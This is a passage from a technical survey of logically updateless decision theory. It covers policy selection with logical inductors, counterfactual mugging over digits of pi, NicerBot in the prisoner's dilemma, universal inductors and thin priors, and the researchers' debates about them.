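There is a short proof that paying yields a total of $-100 + 10{,}000 = 9{,}900$, because the agent can easily prove that medium-length proofs are enough to simulate it. Refusing could yield more only if it also earned the 10,000, which would require a medium-length proof of "if $C$ is true, the agent pays". But if the agent refused, there would also be a medium-length proof that it refuses. Combining the two proofs would give a medium-length proof that $C$ is false, and the model assumes there isn't one, so the agent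 pays.

The commenter then explained a "huge problem" with this result. The designer knows that $C$ is hard to settle, but the agent doesn't know this and can't rule out a medium-length proof that $C$ is false. If such a proof existed, "If $C$ is true, the agent pays" would be provable for every agent, because its first half would be false, and the predictor would also reward agents that refuse to pay. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that its axioms lead to no contradiction within medium-length proofs, which an agent limited to short proofs can't do.

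As a result, the agent never finds out that refusing would bring it nothing. It pays because it can prove what happens if it pays but not what happens if it refuses. The commenter suspected that any agent too weak to determine the coin's outcome would also be too weak to know that the outcome was hard to determine, and doubted that logical induction would help.

Demski replied that an inductor doesn't need a proof of this. It could judge that a coin is hard based on experience with similar statements or on cryptographers' assumptions about which problems are hard. Without a basis for that judgment, it would be right to give some probability to the predictor having settled the coin.

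Suppose the agent in the commenter's model gives probability $h$ to the coin being too hard for the predictor, and considers $C$ equally likely to be true or false in either case. Paying is worth 4,950 whatever $h$ is. Refusing brings 10,000 only if $C$ is false and the predictor can prove it, so refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-h)$. The agent should therefore pay if $h$ is above 1%.

The commenter accepted that an inductor might quickly become confident that a coin is hard. In that case, the agent could run an inductor briefly and use it to choose a successor program. The successor would pay in counterfactual mugging but could still compute the coin when useful, for example to bet on it. Demski pointed out that this leaves open how long to run the inductor, since it might choose a terrible program if run too briefly.

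## Choosing a policy with an earlier stage of the inductor

An agent that stops thinking early can pay in counterfactual mugging, but it gives up everything it would have learned later. Policy selection is meant to avoid this loss. The agent runs its inductor briefly, uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, and then runs the inductor for much longer to get the information the policy needs.

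*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discussed policy selection in general as one of two recent insights into decision theory. Demski later sketched a version for logical inductors in *Predictable Exploration* and defined it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

### Two stages

On round $n$, the agent goes through four steps.

1. It runs the inductor to an early stage $f(n)$, where $f(n)$ is much smaller than $n$. Demski's example is $f(n) = \log n$.
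2. It uses the early expectations $E_{f(n)}$ to choose the policy with the highest expected utility from a list $\Pi_n$.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage $n$.
4. It gives the prices $P_n$ to the chosen policy, which is a program that reads them and returns an action.

Writing $m$ for $f(n)$, the policy that looks best to the early stage is

$$\text{best}_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_n} E_m\bigl(U_x \mid f(x) = m \wedge \text{policy}_x = \pi\bigr).$$

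The agent follows this policy except when it explores, and then it picks a policy from the list at random.

The formula refers to an unspecified round $x$ because the early stage may have no beliefs about round $n$. On round 1,000,000, with logarithms to base 2 rounded down, the early stage is stage 19. A statement that mentions the number 1,000,000 may be too long for the market to be trading it yet, so the formula uses stage 19 to estimate which policy would be best on a round whose early stage is 19. Every round from 524,288 to 1,048,575 has that early stage, so they all get the same answer as long as the list stays the same. Demski expects this to do little harm, because the policy can look up statements about the real $n$ later. He also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential computing time can't exploit, so that stage $m$ has good beliefs about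 statements that mention $m$.

A policy can be as simple as "always one-box", which ignores $P_n$. LIEDT is also a policy, since it only compares the expected utilities of the actions at stage $n$. In Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, the best policy only has to check which value $P_n$ indicates for the bit. If the early stage doesn't know the bit, it should come to choose this policy. An agent that chose its action at the early stage couldn't use the bit.

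Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, which also chooses a program after a limited amount of thinking. Demski replied that policy selection is precisely defined and only mostly updateless, and that $f$ determines how updateless it is. He did not expect it to succeed on any problem where UDT 2 would fail.

### Exploration that others can foresee

LIEDT and LICDT have to explore by taking actions that their own inductor can't predict. Policy selection removes this constraint by using an earlier stage of the inductor to choose a policy and a later stage to act.

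The sentence that triggers exploration now refers to prices at stage $f(n)$. At that stage the inductor can't predict whether the agent is about to explore, so every policy keeps a nonzero probability and the expectation conditional on it stays well defined. But a predictor that can run the inductor somewhat past stage $f(n)$ can work out that the agent is exploring and which policy it has picked.

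In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the first box holds $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that stage $n$ assigns to one-boxing, and leaving the second box behind costs 1. Surprise exploration led a habitual one-boxer to two-box. Now suppose the agent explores the policy "always two-box", and $f(n)$ is small enough that stage $n$ can determine this. Then $p$ is close to 0 and the agent gets almost nothing. If it instead explores "always one-box", $p$ is close to 1 and it gets about 9. The early stage therefore learns to prefer one-boxing, even though the predictor is no better than before.

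Predictable exploration over single actions would be enough for Newcomb's problem, but *Predictable Exploration* explains why it would do badly in games. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma explores cooperation and the other player can predict this, the other player may defect. The agent then learns to defect too. It also gets no information about randomized play, which it needs in matching pennies. Exploring over policies lets the agent try out rules such as "cooperate if the other player probably will". It can also predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict.

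### Why the list of policies must grow slowly

The agent has to add policies to its list over time, or the list might never include the best one. If it adds them too quickly, it will know little about most of the policies on the list at any time. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate then tends to select one whose value is overestimated. Suppose 1,000 policies are each worth 5, and the early stage's estimates are off by independent random amounts of up to 1 in either direction. The highest estimate will be close to 6, but the chosen policy will be worth only 5.

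Traders can correct this overestimation if the list of policies is short enough. Suppose the chosen policy regularly earns $\delta$ less than its estimate. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it may be unable to single out the policy with the highest estimate. But it can bet that each policy whose estimate is within some margin smaller than $\delta$ of the highest will earn less than estimated. This bet makes money as long as the overestimation continues, so the overestimation can't persist in a logical inductor.

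The list must grow slowly enough that the trader has time to go through it at stage $f(n)$. Demski did not work out how slowly, but thought it quite likely that some rate would work.

A short list of policies has to leave out almost all the possible functions from market prices to actions, because there are far too many for an early stage to reason about. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that policies could depend on a few key beliefs, such as how likely the other player is to cooperate, but it gives no general method for choosing those beliefs.

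### Results on the test problems

Demski's verdicts rest on informal arguments, not full proofs, about what the agent does as $n$ goes to infinity. A slow-growing $f$ delays all of the predicted behavior.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent converges to taking the 10, because exploration ruins the wealthy trader just as it does under LIEDT.

An agent that chooses its policy with stage $f(n)$ of the inductor pays in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin if the coin is still too hard for the market to predict at that stage. The prices at the later stage may show that the agent has lost, but by then the agent has already chosen the policy of paying.

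The agent also refuses XOR blackmail. Unlike LICDT, it compares the policies of paying and refusing before any letter arrives, so the only difference it finds is that paying costs money.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs the inductor to stage $g(n)$, which is earlier than $n$. If $f(n)$ is small enough compared with $g(n)$, the predictor can work out which policy the agent chose and respond to it, so the agent learns to one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can do slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to that probability, each percentage point of two-boxing costs $10,000 and brings in $10, so the agent always one-boxes.

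A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that reasons by proof can't easily copy this. Suppose the agent uses Peano arithmetic, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent that looked only for short proofs could show that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find a proof of this and fill the box. It would find no better option, so it would one-box. But it would also stop early in problems where thinking longer would help. To decide when to stop, it would have to prove that the predictor makes no false predictions, early enough that the predictor could still foresee its choice. According to the comment, it is very unlikely that any proof length allows both. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger proof system without proving it sound, so there is quite likely a period when it trusts the predictor and the predictor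 can still foresee its choice.

Demski adds a problem in which the information to ignore is the agent's own existence. A creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs a program only after predicting that it will plant them. The agent doesn't value flowers and would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If the early stage doesn't yet know whether the creator ran the program, it chooses to plant flowers, for the same reason that it one-boxes. But if the agent starts with axioms about itself or data from its senses, which might seem natural, the early stage could infer that it exists and would then see no reason to plant anything.

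Policy selection still fails on Troll Bridge because a slower $f$ only delays the proof that crossing is bad. If the proof appeared at stage 50 and $f$ were the base-2 logarithm, the agent would stop crossing after about $10^{15}$ rounds. That one proof covers all sufficiently large $n$, whereas each round can have a new, harder logical coin.

### NicerBot

Demski was least sure about the prisoner's dilemma. He thought the agent might plausibly choose a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than $P_n$ assigns to the other player cooperating. The agent can randomize using self-referential sentences, as it does for exploration.

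Suppose that the surplus is 0.02, and that the payoffs are the ones used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, and NicerBot knows this, the other player's expected payoff is

$$3(q + 0.02) + 1 - q = 1.06 + 2q$$

for $q$ up to 0.98. The other player therefore gains by cooperating more. Above 0.98, NicerBot is already certain to cooperate, so any further cooperation only costs the other player money. The best reply is to cooperate 98% of the time, which gives the other player 3.02 and NicerBot 2.94.

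Because of this, two NicerBots are not in an exact equilibrium. When both always cooperate, they get 3 each, but either could gain by cooperating slightly less. Demski thought the players' strategies might fluctuate near NicerBot.

The surplus is meant to start cooperation, because two players who only matched each other's probability of cooperating could settle on any value, including zero. Two NicerBots each cooperate with slightly higher probability than they expect from the other, which pushes both towards full cooperation.

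The policy works only against certain opponents. LIEDT and LICDT defect against it, as they do against an opponent that imitates them. NicerBot loses little when they do, because it then cooperates on only about 2% of rounds. It averages 0.98, compared with 1 for always defecting.

*Predictable Exploration* describes a hypothetical, more sophisticated opponent that could cause more trouble. This opponent defects against NicerBot and cooperates only with "NicerBot++", which has a much larger surplus. It gives up some money at first to teach the agent this more generous policy. If the surplus is 0.4, the opponent does best by cooperating 60% of the time, which earns it 3.4 and the agent 1.8. The agent might accept this because mutual defection would earn it only 1.

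Demski did not know what game theory for policy-selecting agents would look like in general. Their policies can respond to any statement that has a price in the market, including statements unrelated to the game, so two agents might coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. He also expected the results to change dramatically if the agents used different functions $f$.

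### Judging strategies by their average performance

Demski had earlier tried to get updateless behavior without going back to an early stage. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, the agent faces a sequence of problems and has a finite list of strategies. On each round, it calculates the average utility that each strategy would have earned so far. It switches to the leading strategy only if that strategy is ahead of its current one by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. Without the margin, it might switch back and forth forever between two almost equally good strategies.

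Demski proved that this agent's long-run average comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategy on the list, under two conditions. Each strategy's average must converge, and any two strategies that agree from some round onwards must have the same long-run average. The second condition means that early mistakes don't change the long-run average. Once the averages have nearly settled, the agent stops switching and follows one strategy from then on. The guarantee fails if a single early decision affects every later payoff.

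This agent pays in counterfactual mugging even if it has already computed the digit, because paying has the higher average payoff over consecutive digits of pi. Learning that it lost this time doesn't change that average. A commenter suggested that averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty. Demski agreed that one could see it this way, and compared it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence the agent is facing.

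Choosing the sequence is difficult. If it includes only the rounds on which the digit is even, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses. The agent's situation is the same in both cases, but the designer has placed it in a different sequence. No agent can do well on both sequences, because the even rounds belong to both and the best action on them differs. Demski compared the sequence to a prior and thought a broader one was usually better, but had little hope of finding a universal one.

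The approach also assumes a correct account of what each strategy would have earned. This solves the five-and-ten problem "by decree", because the agent never has to learn what taking the 10 would earn.

Demski preferred policy selection because it produces similar behavior without an arbitrary choice of sequence. It also learns the value of a policy by exploring, so it doesn't need the answers supplied in advance. But the designer has to choose $f$, which can change the agent's behavior as much as the choice of sequence did.

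### When to choose the policy

The inductor's beliefs at the early stage must be good enough to judge policies sensibly, but must not include the facts that the agent ought to ignore. Suppose an inductor's beliefs become reliable at stage 100, and it can settle the logical coin for round $n$ by stage $\sqrt[3]{n}$. On round 1,000,000, it can then settle the coin at stage 100, as soon as its beliefs become reliable.

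| $f(n)$ | Early stage on round 1,000,000 | Round on which the early stage reaches 100 | Behavior from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 1,000 | 10,000 | Refuses, because it already knows the coin |
| $\sqrt[4]{n}$ | about 32 | 100 million | Pays |
| $\log_2 n$ | about 20 | about $10^{30}$ | Pays |

The fourth root works well here, but a designer would have to know how hard the coins are to choose it. If the coins were easier, an agent using the fourth root would also know the answer too soon. The logarithm works for many more coins, but it leaves the agent with poor policies for an extremely long time. Nobody can compute in advance when an inductor's beliefs will become reliable, so in practice a designer would have no figure like the 100 used here.

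Demski regarded this as a real trade-off. An agent that pays over easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously, because it chooses its policy before it can rule them out. He was more bothered that policy selection gives no guidance about which $f$ to use. He called the method "just a dirty trick" that offers no insight, though he thought it deserved credit for solving more problems at once than any other trick he knew.

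He did draw one lesson about counterfactuals from it. People find it easy to say what would happen if an agent acted differently because they look at the problem from outside and can imagine putting another agent in it. An agent inside the problem can recover something like this view by going back to a stage when it didn't yet know how things would turn out. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent at an early stage still believes that the prediction depends on its policy, so it can see what one-boxing would achieve. Asymptotic decision theory needs someone to supply an embedder to get this view. But each stage gives a somewhat different view, and none stands out as correct.

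Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once what to do about them. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognize a mugging. Armstrong also suggested committing to ignore the result of the coin. Demski thought this was fine for that case, but doubted that all information can be divided neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. A policy can respond to a fact in other ways.

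UDT1.01, a related theory, has a rule for which earlier self to consult. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent should defer to the most recent version of itself that could still commit to the action and had an opinion about what the commitment would achieve. Of the versions that qualify, the most recent knows the most. This rule would replace a fixed $f$ with a stage that depends on the problem, but its author couldn't simply use a logical inductor in UDT1.01.

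According to *coherent care*, one of the main philosophical questions for updateless theories in general is still which mathematical truths the prior should contain. Choosing $f$ answers this question indirectly, because the prior then contains whatever the inductor happens to have learned by stage $f(n)$.

### Adding more stages

If an early stage can choose how to use a later one, a still earlier stage could choose how to use the early one. Richard Ngo proposed running the inductor to stage $f(f(n))$ and using it to decide how stage $f(n)$ should choose the policy for stage $n$. If $f$ is the square root, then on round 1,000,000, stage 32 would determine how stage 1,000 chooses the policy. *Predictable Exploration* had suggested that a similar hierarchy might help against opponents who try to teach the agent to be generous. A commenter there argued for starting early in general, because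 an agent can put off a decision but can't go back and make it sooner.

Letting earlier stages choose the policy gives the most power to the earliest stage, which has the worst beliefs. Demski told Ngo that it would be better to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, because it took them seriously early on, while one that updates too much could miss out on cooperation with distant agents that reason as it does.

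Martín Soto, whose CV lists a 2023 technical report with Demski and Alex Appel on logically updateless decision-making, had tried adding stages. Soto agreed that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but pointed out that they also let the earliest stage make more silly decisions. In Soto's view, an early stage's chaos is the same thing as its lack of information, so no procedure can remove the chaos while keeping the agent ignorant. To choose the right stage in every case, the agent would have to know which information to use, which it could learn only by thinking for a long time or know from the start by having a lucky prior. Soto concluded that researchers should study which choices work for human priors and real problems instead of looking for a general theorem.

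Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection to Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this, and policy selection works the same way, since the later stage learns freely. But the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information, and Soto argued that no rule can settle this independently of the past self's beliefs.

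### An early stage that keeps learning

Soto proposed "slow-learning policy selection" as a better description of how real agents behave. A small agent, which can do only short computations, recommends policies to a big agent, which follows them far into the future. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly. If it thinks paying in counterfactual mugging is right, the big agent will pay for a long time, though the small agent may eventually change its mind and recommend something else.

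In Demski's version, the early stage also improves as $n$ grows, but each round is a separate problem and the agent cares only about that round's utility. Soto's version concerns one agent over its whole life. If the predictor came back every week with the same losing coin toss, this agent would presumably pay until the small agent learned the result, and then stop. This limits the loss, but makes the agent's willingness to pay depend on how fast the small agent learns. Soto believes any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because agents can't escape the trade-off between updating and not updating.

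A reply to Soto questioned whether the trade-off is always real. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can know the prediction without harm as long as it doesn't use it when choosing its policy. It can apply the policy to the prediction immediately afterwards, which turns the problem into Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. On this view, the agent's reasoning about its policy needs to stay simple enough for others to follow. This approach may work when the agent can separate the prediction from everything else it knows. But a logical inductor's prices mix all its knowledge together, so policy selection can keep a fact out of the choice only by choosing before the inductor learns it.

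## Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

Policy selection goes back to an early stage of the inductor because the agent has no other record of what it believed before it learned a fact. A Bayesian agent has such a record in its prior, a fixed assignment of probabilities that it conditions on evidence to get its current beliefs. In counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, it can therefore use its prior to choose a policy even after seeing tails, and use the evidence only to look up what the policy requires.

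A logical inductor's first prices can't serve as a prior because they can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an inductor might be certain for a time that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. It would eventually correct the mistake, but an agent that chose its policy before then might be stuck with a policy based on it.

A logical inductor's prices improve because its traders keep computing, not because the early prices are conditioned on theorems. As Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem*, traders learn many logical facts "behind the scenes". The inductor keeps no separate list of these facts that an agent could set aside.

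### Inductors that see no theorems

Soon after researchers introduced logical induction, Garrabrant proposed the universal inductor, a variant that looks more like a Bayesian prior. It is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings. It is also a logical inductor whose deductive process is empty, so it receives no theorems. Its probabilities satisfy the laws of probability at every stage, so even an early stage has sensible conditional probabilities.

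A universal inductor can be defined without any theorems and conditioned on them later. Suppose each bit stands for a mathematical statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Conditioning the inductor at each stage $n$ on the theorems of Peano arithmetic proved by then gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and conditioning the same inductor on the theorems of ZFC gives one for ZFC. Garrabrant thought that separating the beliefs from the theorems in this way would help build a logically updateless agent.

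A universal inductor also learns well from ordinary evidence. A standard ideal for predicting sequences is the universal semimeasure $M$, which gives more weight to strings that short programs can produce. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities $P_\infty$ that an inductor approaches in the limit satisfy

$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma)$$

for every finite string $\sigma$, where $C$ is a positive constant. $M$ itself wouldn't work as a prior over mathematics. As an agent conditioned it on more and more axioms of Peano arithmetic, their joint probability would go to zero, and the conditional probabilities could misbehave. Under $P_\infty$ the joint probability stays above zero.

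But a universal inductor is still not a fixed distribution, because it has to keep changing its probabilities even though it receives no evidence, which a Bayesian would never do. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows this with a trader who bets on how the infinite string begins. The prices of the 1,024 possible 10-bit beginnings add up to $1, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, and a dollar buys at least 1,024 shares in it.

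The trader goes through the finite strings in turn, buying a dollar's worth of shares in each and selling them before buying the next. If prices never change, it gets its dollar back every time, so it never risks more than one dollar. But its possible winnings grow without limit as the strings get longer, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

This argument applies even to $P_\infty$, so an agent that could skip to the final probabilities would no longer have a logical inductor. According to the post, this suggests that the criterion is too strong, since the trader might get rich only in a world with no finite description. Eisenstat and a colleague later worked on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. But relaxing the criterion doesn't provide an updateless prior, because $P_\infty$ already reflects the result of every computation that finishes.

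### An updateless agent that already knew the digits

Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent from a universal inductor and published the attempt as a failure. The agent's deductive part produces a list of logical facts, and its decision part chooses a policy that assigns an action, 0 or 1, to every list the deductive part might produce.

Each infinite string represents a possible world. The decision part groups the worlds by the policy the agent follows in them and uses the universal inductor to calculate each group's expected utility. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility without using the list of facts. The agent then applies that policy to the list. This is close to UDT 1.1, with the universal inductor supplying the prior.

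Garrabrant thought this proposal had many problems but concentrated on one. A universal inductor's uncertainty is about which theory describes its string of bits, not about what a computation outputs. If the string begins with the binary digits of pi, the inductor can continue it without any information connecting the digits to circles or arithmetic. A short program prints all the digits of pi, while a program that prints them correctly for a long time and then prints wrong ones must usually be longer.

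$P_\infty$ gives the infinite string of pi's digits a positive probability, say 0.00100. The probability of the first $n$ digits falls towards this number as $n$ grows. When it reaches 0.00101, the probability that all the remaining digits are also those of pi, given the first $n$, is 0.00100/0.00101, or about 99%. The inductor is then at least 99% sure of the trillionth digit. A policy of paying over that digit is worth $4,950 only to an agent that considers odd and even equally likely, so it isn't worth that much to the inductor.

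In the limit, a logical inductor is uncertain only about questions that the axioms leave open. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor for it never becomes certain either way. Yet an inductor given a sequence of programs that search for a contradiction learns to expect that none of them will find one, however long they run. An updateless agent built on $P_\infty$ could therefore hedge between worlds where arithmetic is consistent and worlds where it isn't, but not between possible values of a digit of pi.

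Garrabrant concluded that updatelessness about the theory was mostly a distraction from updatelessness about computations. A commenter agreed that it had been time to move on, but said the earlier work on complete theories had been useful as an analogy, because asking what a halting oracle would output is a bit like asking what a very long computation would output.

### Thin priors

Garrabrant's agent lacked what Benson-Tilsen calls a thin prior. This would be a computable set of beliefs that the agent could work out more precisely by thinking longer, without taking in any new logical facts. Benson-Tilsen counts a prior as taking in a fact when it starts to penalize worlds where the fact is false. The prior would also have to contain information about what different policies lead to, and the agent would have to be able to use the results of later computations.

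These requirements are hard to meet all at once because working out a policy's consequences takes computation, and computation produces logical facts. Benson-Tilsen asks how one can "meta-think without doing any actual thinking". For ordinary uncertainty, the usual answer to a similar question is the maximum-entropy distribution, which fits the available information and assumes as little else as possible. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces gives each face a probability of one sixth. Researchers have not found a counterpart for uncertainty about the results of computations.

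A universal inductor doesn't give the agent a fixed prior to return to, because its conditional beliefs can change between stages without any new evidence. For example, one stage may be late enough to describe digit $10^{100}$ of pi but much too early to compute it. If the agent conditions that stage on just enough statements to define pi and the number $10^{100}$, the stage might give the digit about a 50% chance of being 1. A far later stage conditioned on the same statements gives a probability close to 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, there is no reasonable way to recover from the later stage the probabilities it would have assigned if the computation had returned 1.

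Benson-Tilsen therefore also considers a function more general than a probability distribution. It would take a list of supposed results, such as "this program outputs 1", and return the agent's best guess about a world where computations behave that way. If these guesses satisfy a certain consistency condition, they are the conditional probabilities of a fixed prior. Causal counterfactuals can violate that condition, so the more general function allows for them.

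Researchers had trouble with such questions before logical induction. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to score theories by how consistent they are, where $A$ counterfactually implies $B$ if adding $B$ to $A$ doesn't change the score. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent after adding either the statement that it is consistent or the statement that it isn't, so by this definition it counterfactually implies both. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposed a different prior with a property that seemed likely to suit updateless decision theory.

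An easier goal is a small prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. Policy selection does something similar on each round. Benson-Tilsen objects that people can say very little about such an agent in general, except that it does whatever looked best at one moment. A small prior would be good enough if it let the agent learn from later computations and the designers understood it well.

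Even a thin prior could contain some logical facts, and the agent would refuse to pay in any mugging based on them. The choice of facts might depend partly on human judgment, in which case mathematics alone wouldn't determine the right prior.

A commenter on *Open problem* thought the traders' hidden learning was worth studying even when no decisions are involved. Some traders might predict badly to influence the people or agents who rely on the market, so the commenter would not fully trust an inductor at a finite stage, even one that had run long enough to learn every logical fact its users knew. Better early beliefs would also help policy selection, but an agent would still need a way to determine which later facts to ignore.

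### A world where a digit of pi is different

A more basic doubt, from a May 2018 forum post, is that an updateless agent can't consult its beliefs about a world where a digit of pi is different, because no such world is well defined. In the post's version of the mugging, the predictor asks the agent for $1 if the digit is 0. If the digit is 1, the agent gets $2 if it would have paid had the digit been 0.

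Suppose the agent uses $P_\infty$, conditioned on enough digits of pi to be nearly certain of the digit in question. If that digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth about $2, because the agent is almost sure it will never have to pay. If the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses. Over many digits, half of them 1, this agent would average $1 per digit, while an agent that always pays would average 50 cents.

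This works only if the predictor falls for the bluff. When the digit is 1, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were 0. In that imagined world, the agent's own calculations would presumably also return 0, so the agent would refuse to pay. According to the post, a predictor would find it very hard to falsify all these calculations.

The market includes every efficient trader. Some compute pi by well-known methods, and others by methods no human has invented yet. Some calculate in encrypted form, and some check their own work and report an error if someone has changed a bit. Others might make trades that encode digits of pi in the price of an obscure statement, where another trader could read them. To make all of them agree that the digit is 0, the predictor would have to alter more and more of mathematics. The post compares this to asking what a program that factors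 matrices would output if matrices had no such factorization.

The predictor could instead change only the calculations of pi that it recognizes. Suppose that the digit is 1 and that two agents use different inductors. In the first agent's inductor, most of the wealth belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor misses. In the simulation, this inductor still assigns high probability to 1, so the agent keeps the policy of paying. In the second agent's inductor, most of the wealth belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor changes, so in the simulation it assigns high probability to 0 and the agent refuses. The predictor rewards only the first agent, although outside the simulation both inductors assign high probability to the real digit.

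The post concludes that this problem is unfair because it rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. The predictor is in effect tampering with the agent's beliefs by feeding it false results. A person probably can't control what they would do if someone convinced them that the moon was about to hit the earth, and it would be unreasonable to choose a policy on that basis.

One definition of logical counterfactuals from forum discussions relies on short proofs rather than rewritten calculations. If the digit is even, the predictor adds "the digit is odd" to the axioms of Peano arithmetic and looks for a proof of what the agent would do. Because the new axioms are inconsistent and prove every possible answer, the definition counts only proofs much shorter than the proof that the digit is even. This can give a definite result for an agent that decides without computing the digit. It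 is less useful for an agent that does compute it, because a proof that follows the agent's calculation step by step will also reveal the contradiction.

### Looking at a related bit first

The post also argues that an agent should learn as much as it can before choosing a policy, as long as the predictor leaves that information unchanged in its imagined world. In the post's example, an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit has a 75% chance of matching it. The mugging concerns the second bit, with the same payments of $2 and $1.

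An agent that pays unconditionally gets $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ dollars on average. Suppose instead that it looks at the auxiliary bit first. If the bit is 1, paying is worth $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$, so it pays. If the bit is 0, paying is worth $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.25$, so it refuses and gets nothing. Its average is 0.625 dollars, which is better than paying unconditionally.

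This assumes that the auxiliary bit is the same in the predictor's imagined world as in the real one. A different predictor might always set the auxiliary bit to 0 when it imagines the second bit as 0. The reward would then depend only on what the agent does after seeing a 0.

| Policy | Average if the predictor keeps the auxiliary bit | Average if the predictor sets it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
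| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

With the second predictor, an agent that looks before deciding never pays, because paying can't earn it anything after a 1 and loses 25 cents on average after a 0. It therefore gets nothing, while an agent that chose its policy before looking could average 0.625.

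The general result concerns information $X$ that stays fixed in the predictor's imagined world and a state $Y$ that may differ there. Let $R(\pi, Y)$ be the payoff when the agent's policy for responding to $Y$ is $\pi$. Then

$$E_X\Bigl[\max_\pi E\bigl(R(\pi,Y) \mid X\bigr)\Bigr] \ \ge\ \max_\pi E\bigl(R(\pi,Y)\bigr).$$

The left side is the value of choosing a policy after learning $X$, and the right side is the value of choosing one without learning $X$. In the example, they are 0.625 and 0.5. The proof is the usual argument that free information never lowers expected value, applied to policies instead of actions. It assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor.

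This partly answers how ignorant an agent should be about the 300-digit number in the earlier mugging. If the predictor's imagined composite number also has no prime factor below 100, the agent can safely use that fact, and should then pay, which has an expected gain of $22. If the predictor imagines a composite number with a small factor, the agent would lose its reward by refusing to pay over such numbers. The right amount of ignorance therefore depends on how the predictor constructs its imagined world, which the agent may not know.

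### A mugging that doesn't alter anyone's beliefs

One commenter on the 2018 post disputed the claim that the inductor would have learned the digit. If the digit is distant enough that no efficient program can compute it in time, an inductor at a finite stage can't predict it. The bluffing agent relied on $P_\infty$, or on a stage late enough to give much the same probabilities. An agent using an earlier stage would still be unsure of the digit and would agree to pay.

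That reply doesn't explain what a predictor should imagine when the agent goes on to compute the digit. Another comment avoids the question by describing a mugging in which the predictor never has to imagine a false result. Suppose nobody can learn anything about the parity of the $10^{10}$th digit of pi in $10^5$ steps of computation, but anyone can compute it in $10^{100}$ steps. Everyone has $10^5$ steps at first and $10^{100}$ steps later.

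At the early time, the predictor sets $p$ to its probability that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. By the later time, everyone can compute the digit. If it is even, the predictor tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and pays the agent $10 on heads. If the digit is odd, the agent may choose to pay $1.

An agent that is certain to pay, and that the predictor forecasts correctly, expects $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.50$ dollars at the early time. An agent that is certain to refuse expects nothing. Once the digit turns out to be odd, the agent can save a dollar by refusing, as in the original mugging. But the predictor hasn't given a simulated agent false results. It didn't know the parity either when it set $p$, so "the digit is odd" was an ordinary possibility. The predictor could be a logical inductor or have an incentive to report its honest estimate,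 as Bob does in the card game.

This example refutes the claim that a logical mugging must involve tampering with the agent's beliefs. The 2018 argument is stronger against predictors that already know the digit and run the agent with a false digit, as in Nesov's original version, which Dai objected to in 2009 for a similar reason. The argument also does not apply to Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, because Peano arithmetic is consistent with either value of the bit.

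In the version without tampering, the agent doesn't need a thin prior. It can choose its policy using the stage its inductor had reached when the predictor set $p$, as long as the inductor could already evaluate the offer at that stage. This works because everyone has the same computing power at that time and the agent knows when the predictor made its forecast. If the agent doesn't know that, or doesn't know how much the predictor had computed by then, it again has to guess which stage to use.

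## Whether an agent would keep its own decision rule

An agent that chooses its policy from an earlier stage has to ignore things it now knows, which is hard to defend from its current point of view. The main argument for doing so is that the agent would have wanted it beforehand. Suppose an agent's rule is to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for $100 after a coin lands tails. The day before the toss, the agent learns that it can rewrite its own program and that the predictor is coming. Rewriting the program to pay after tails would raise the agent's expected winnings from nothing to $4,950, so by its own rule it should make the change. It would even pay a programmer up to $4,950 to do it.

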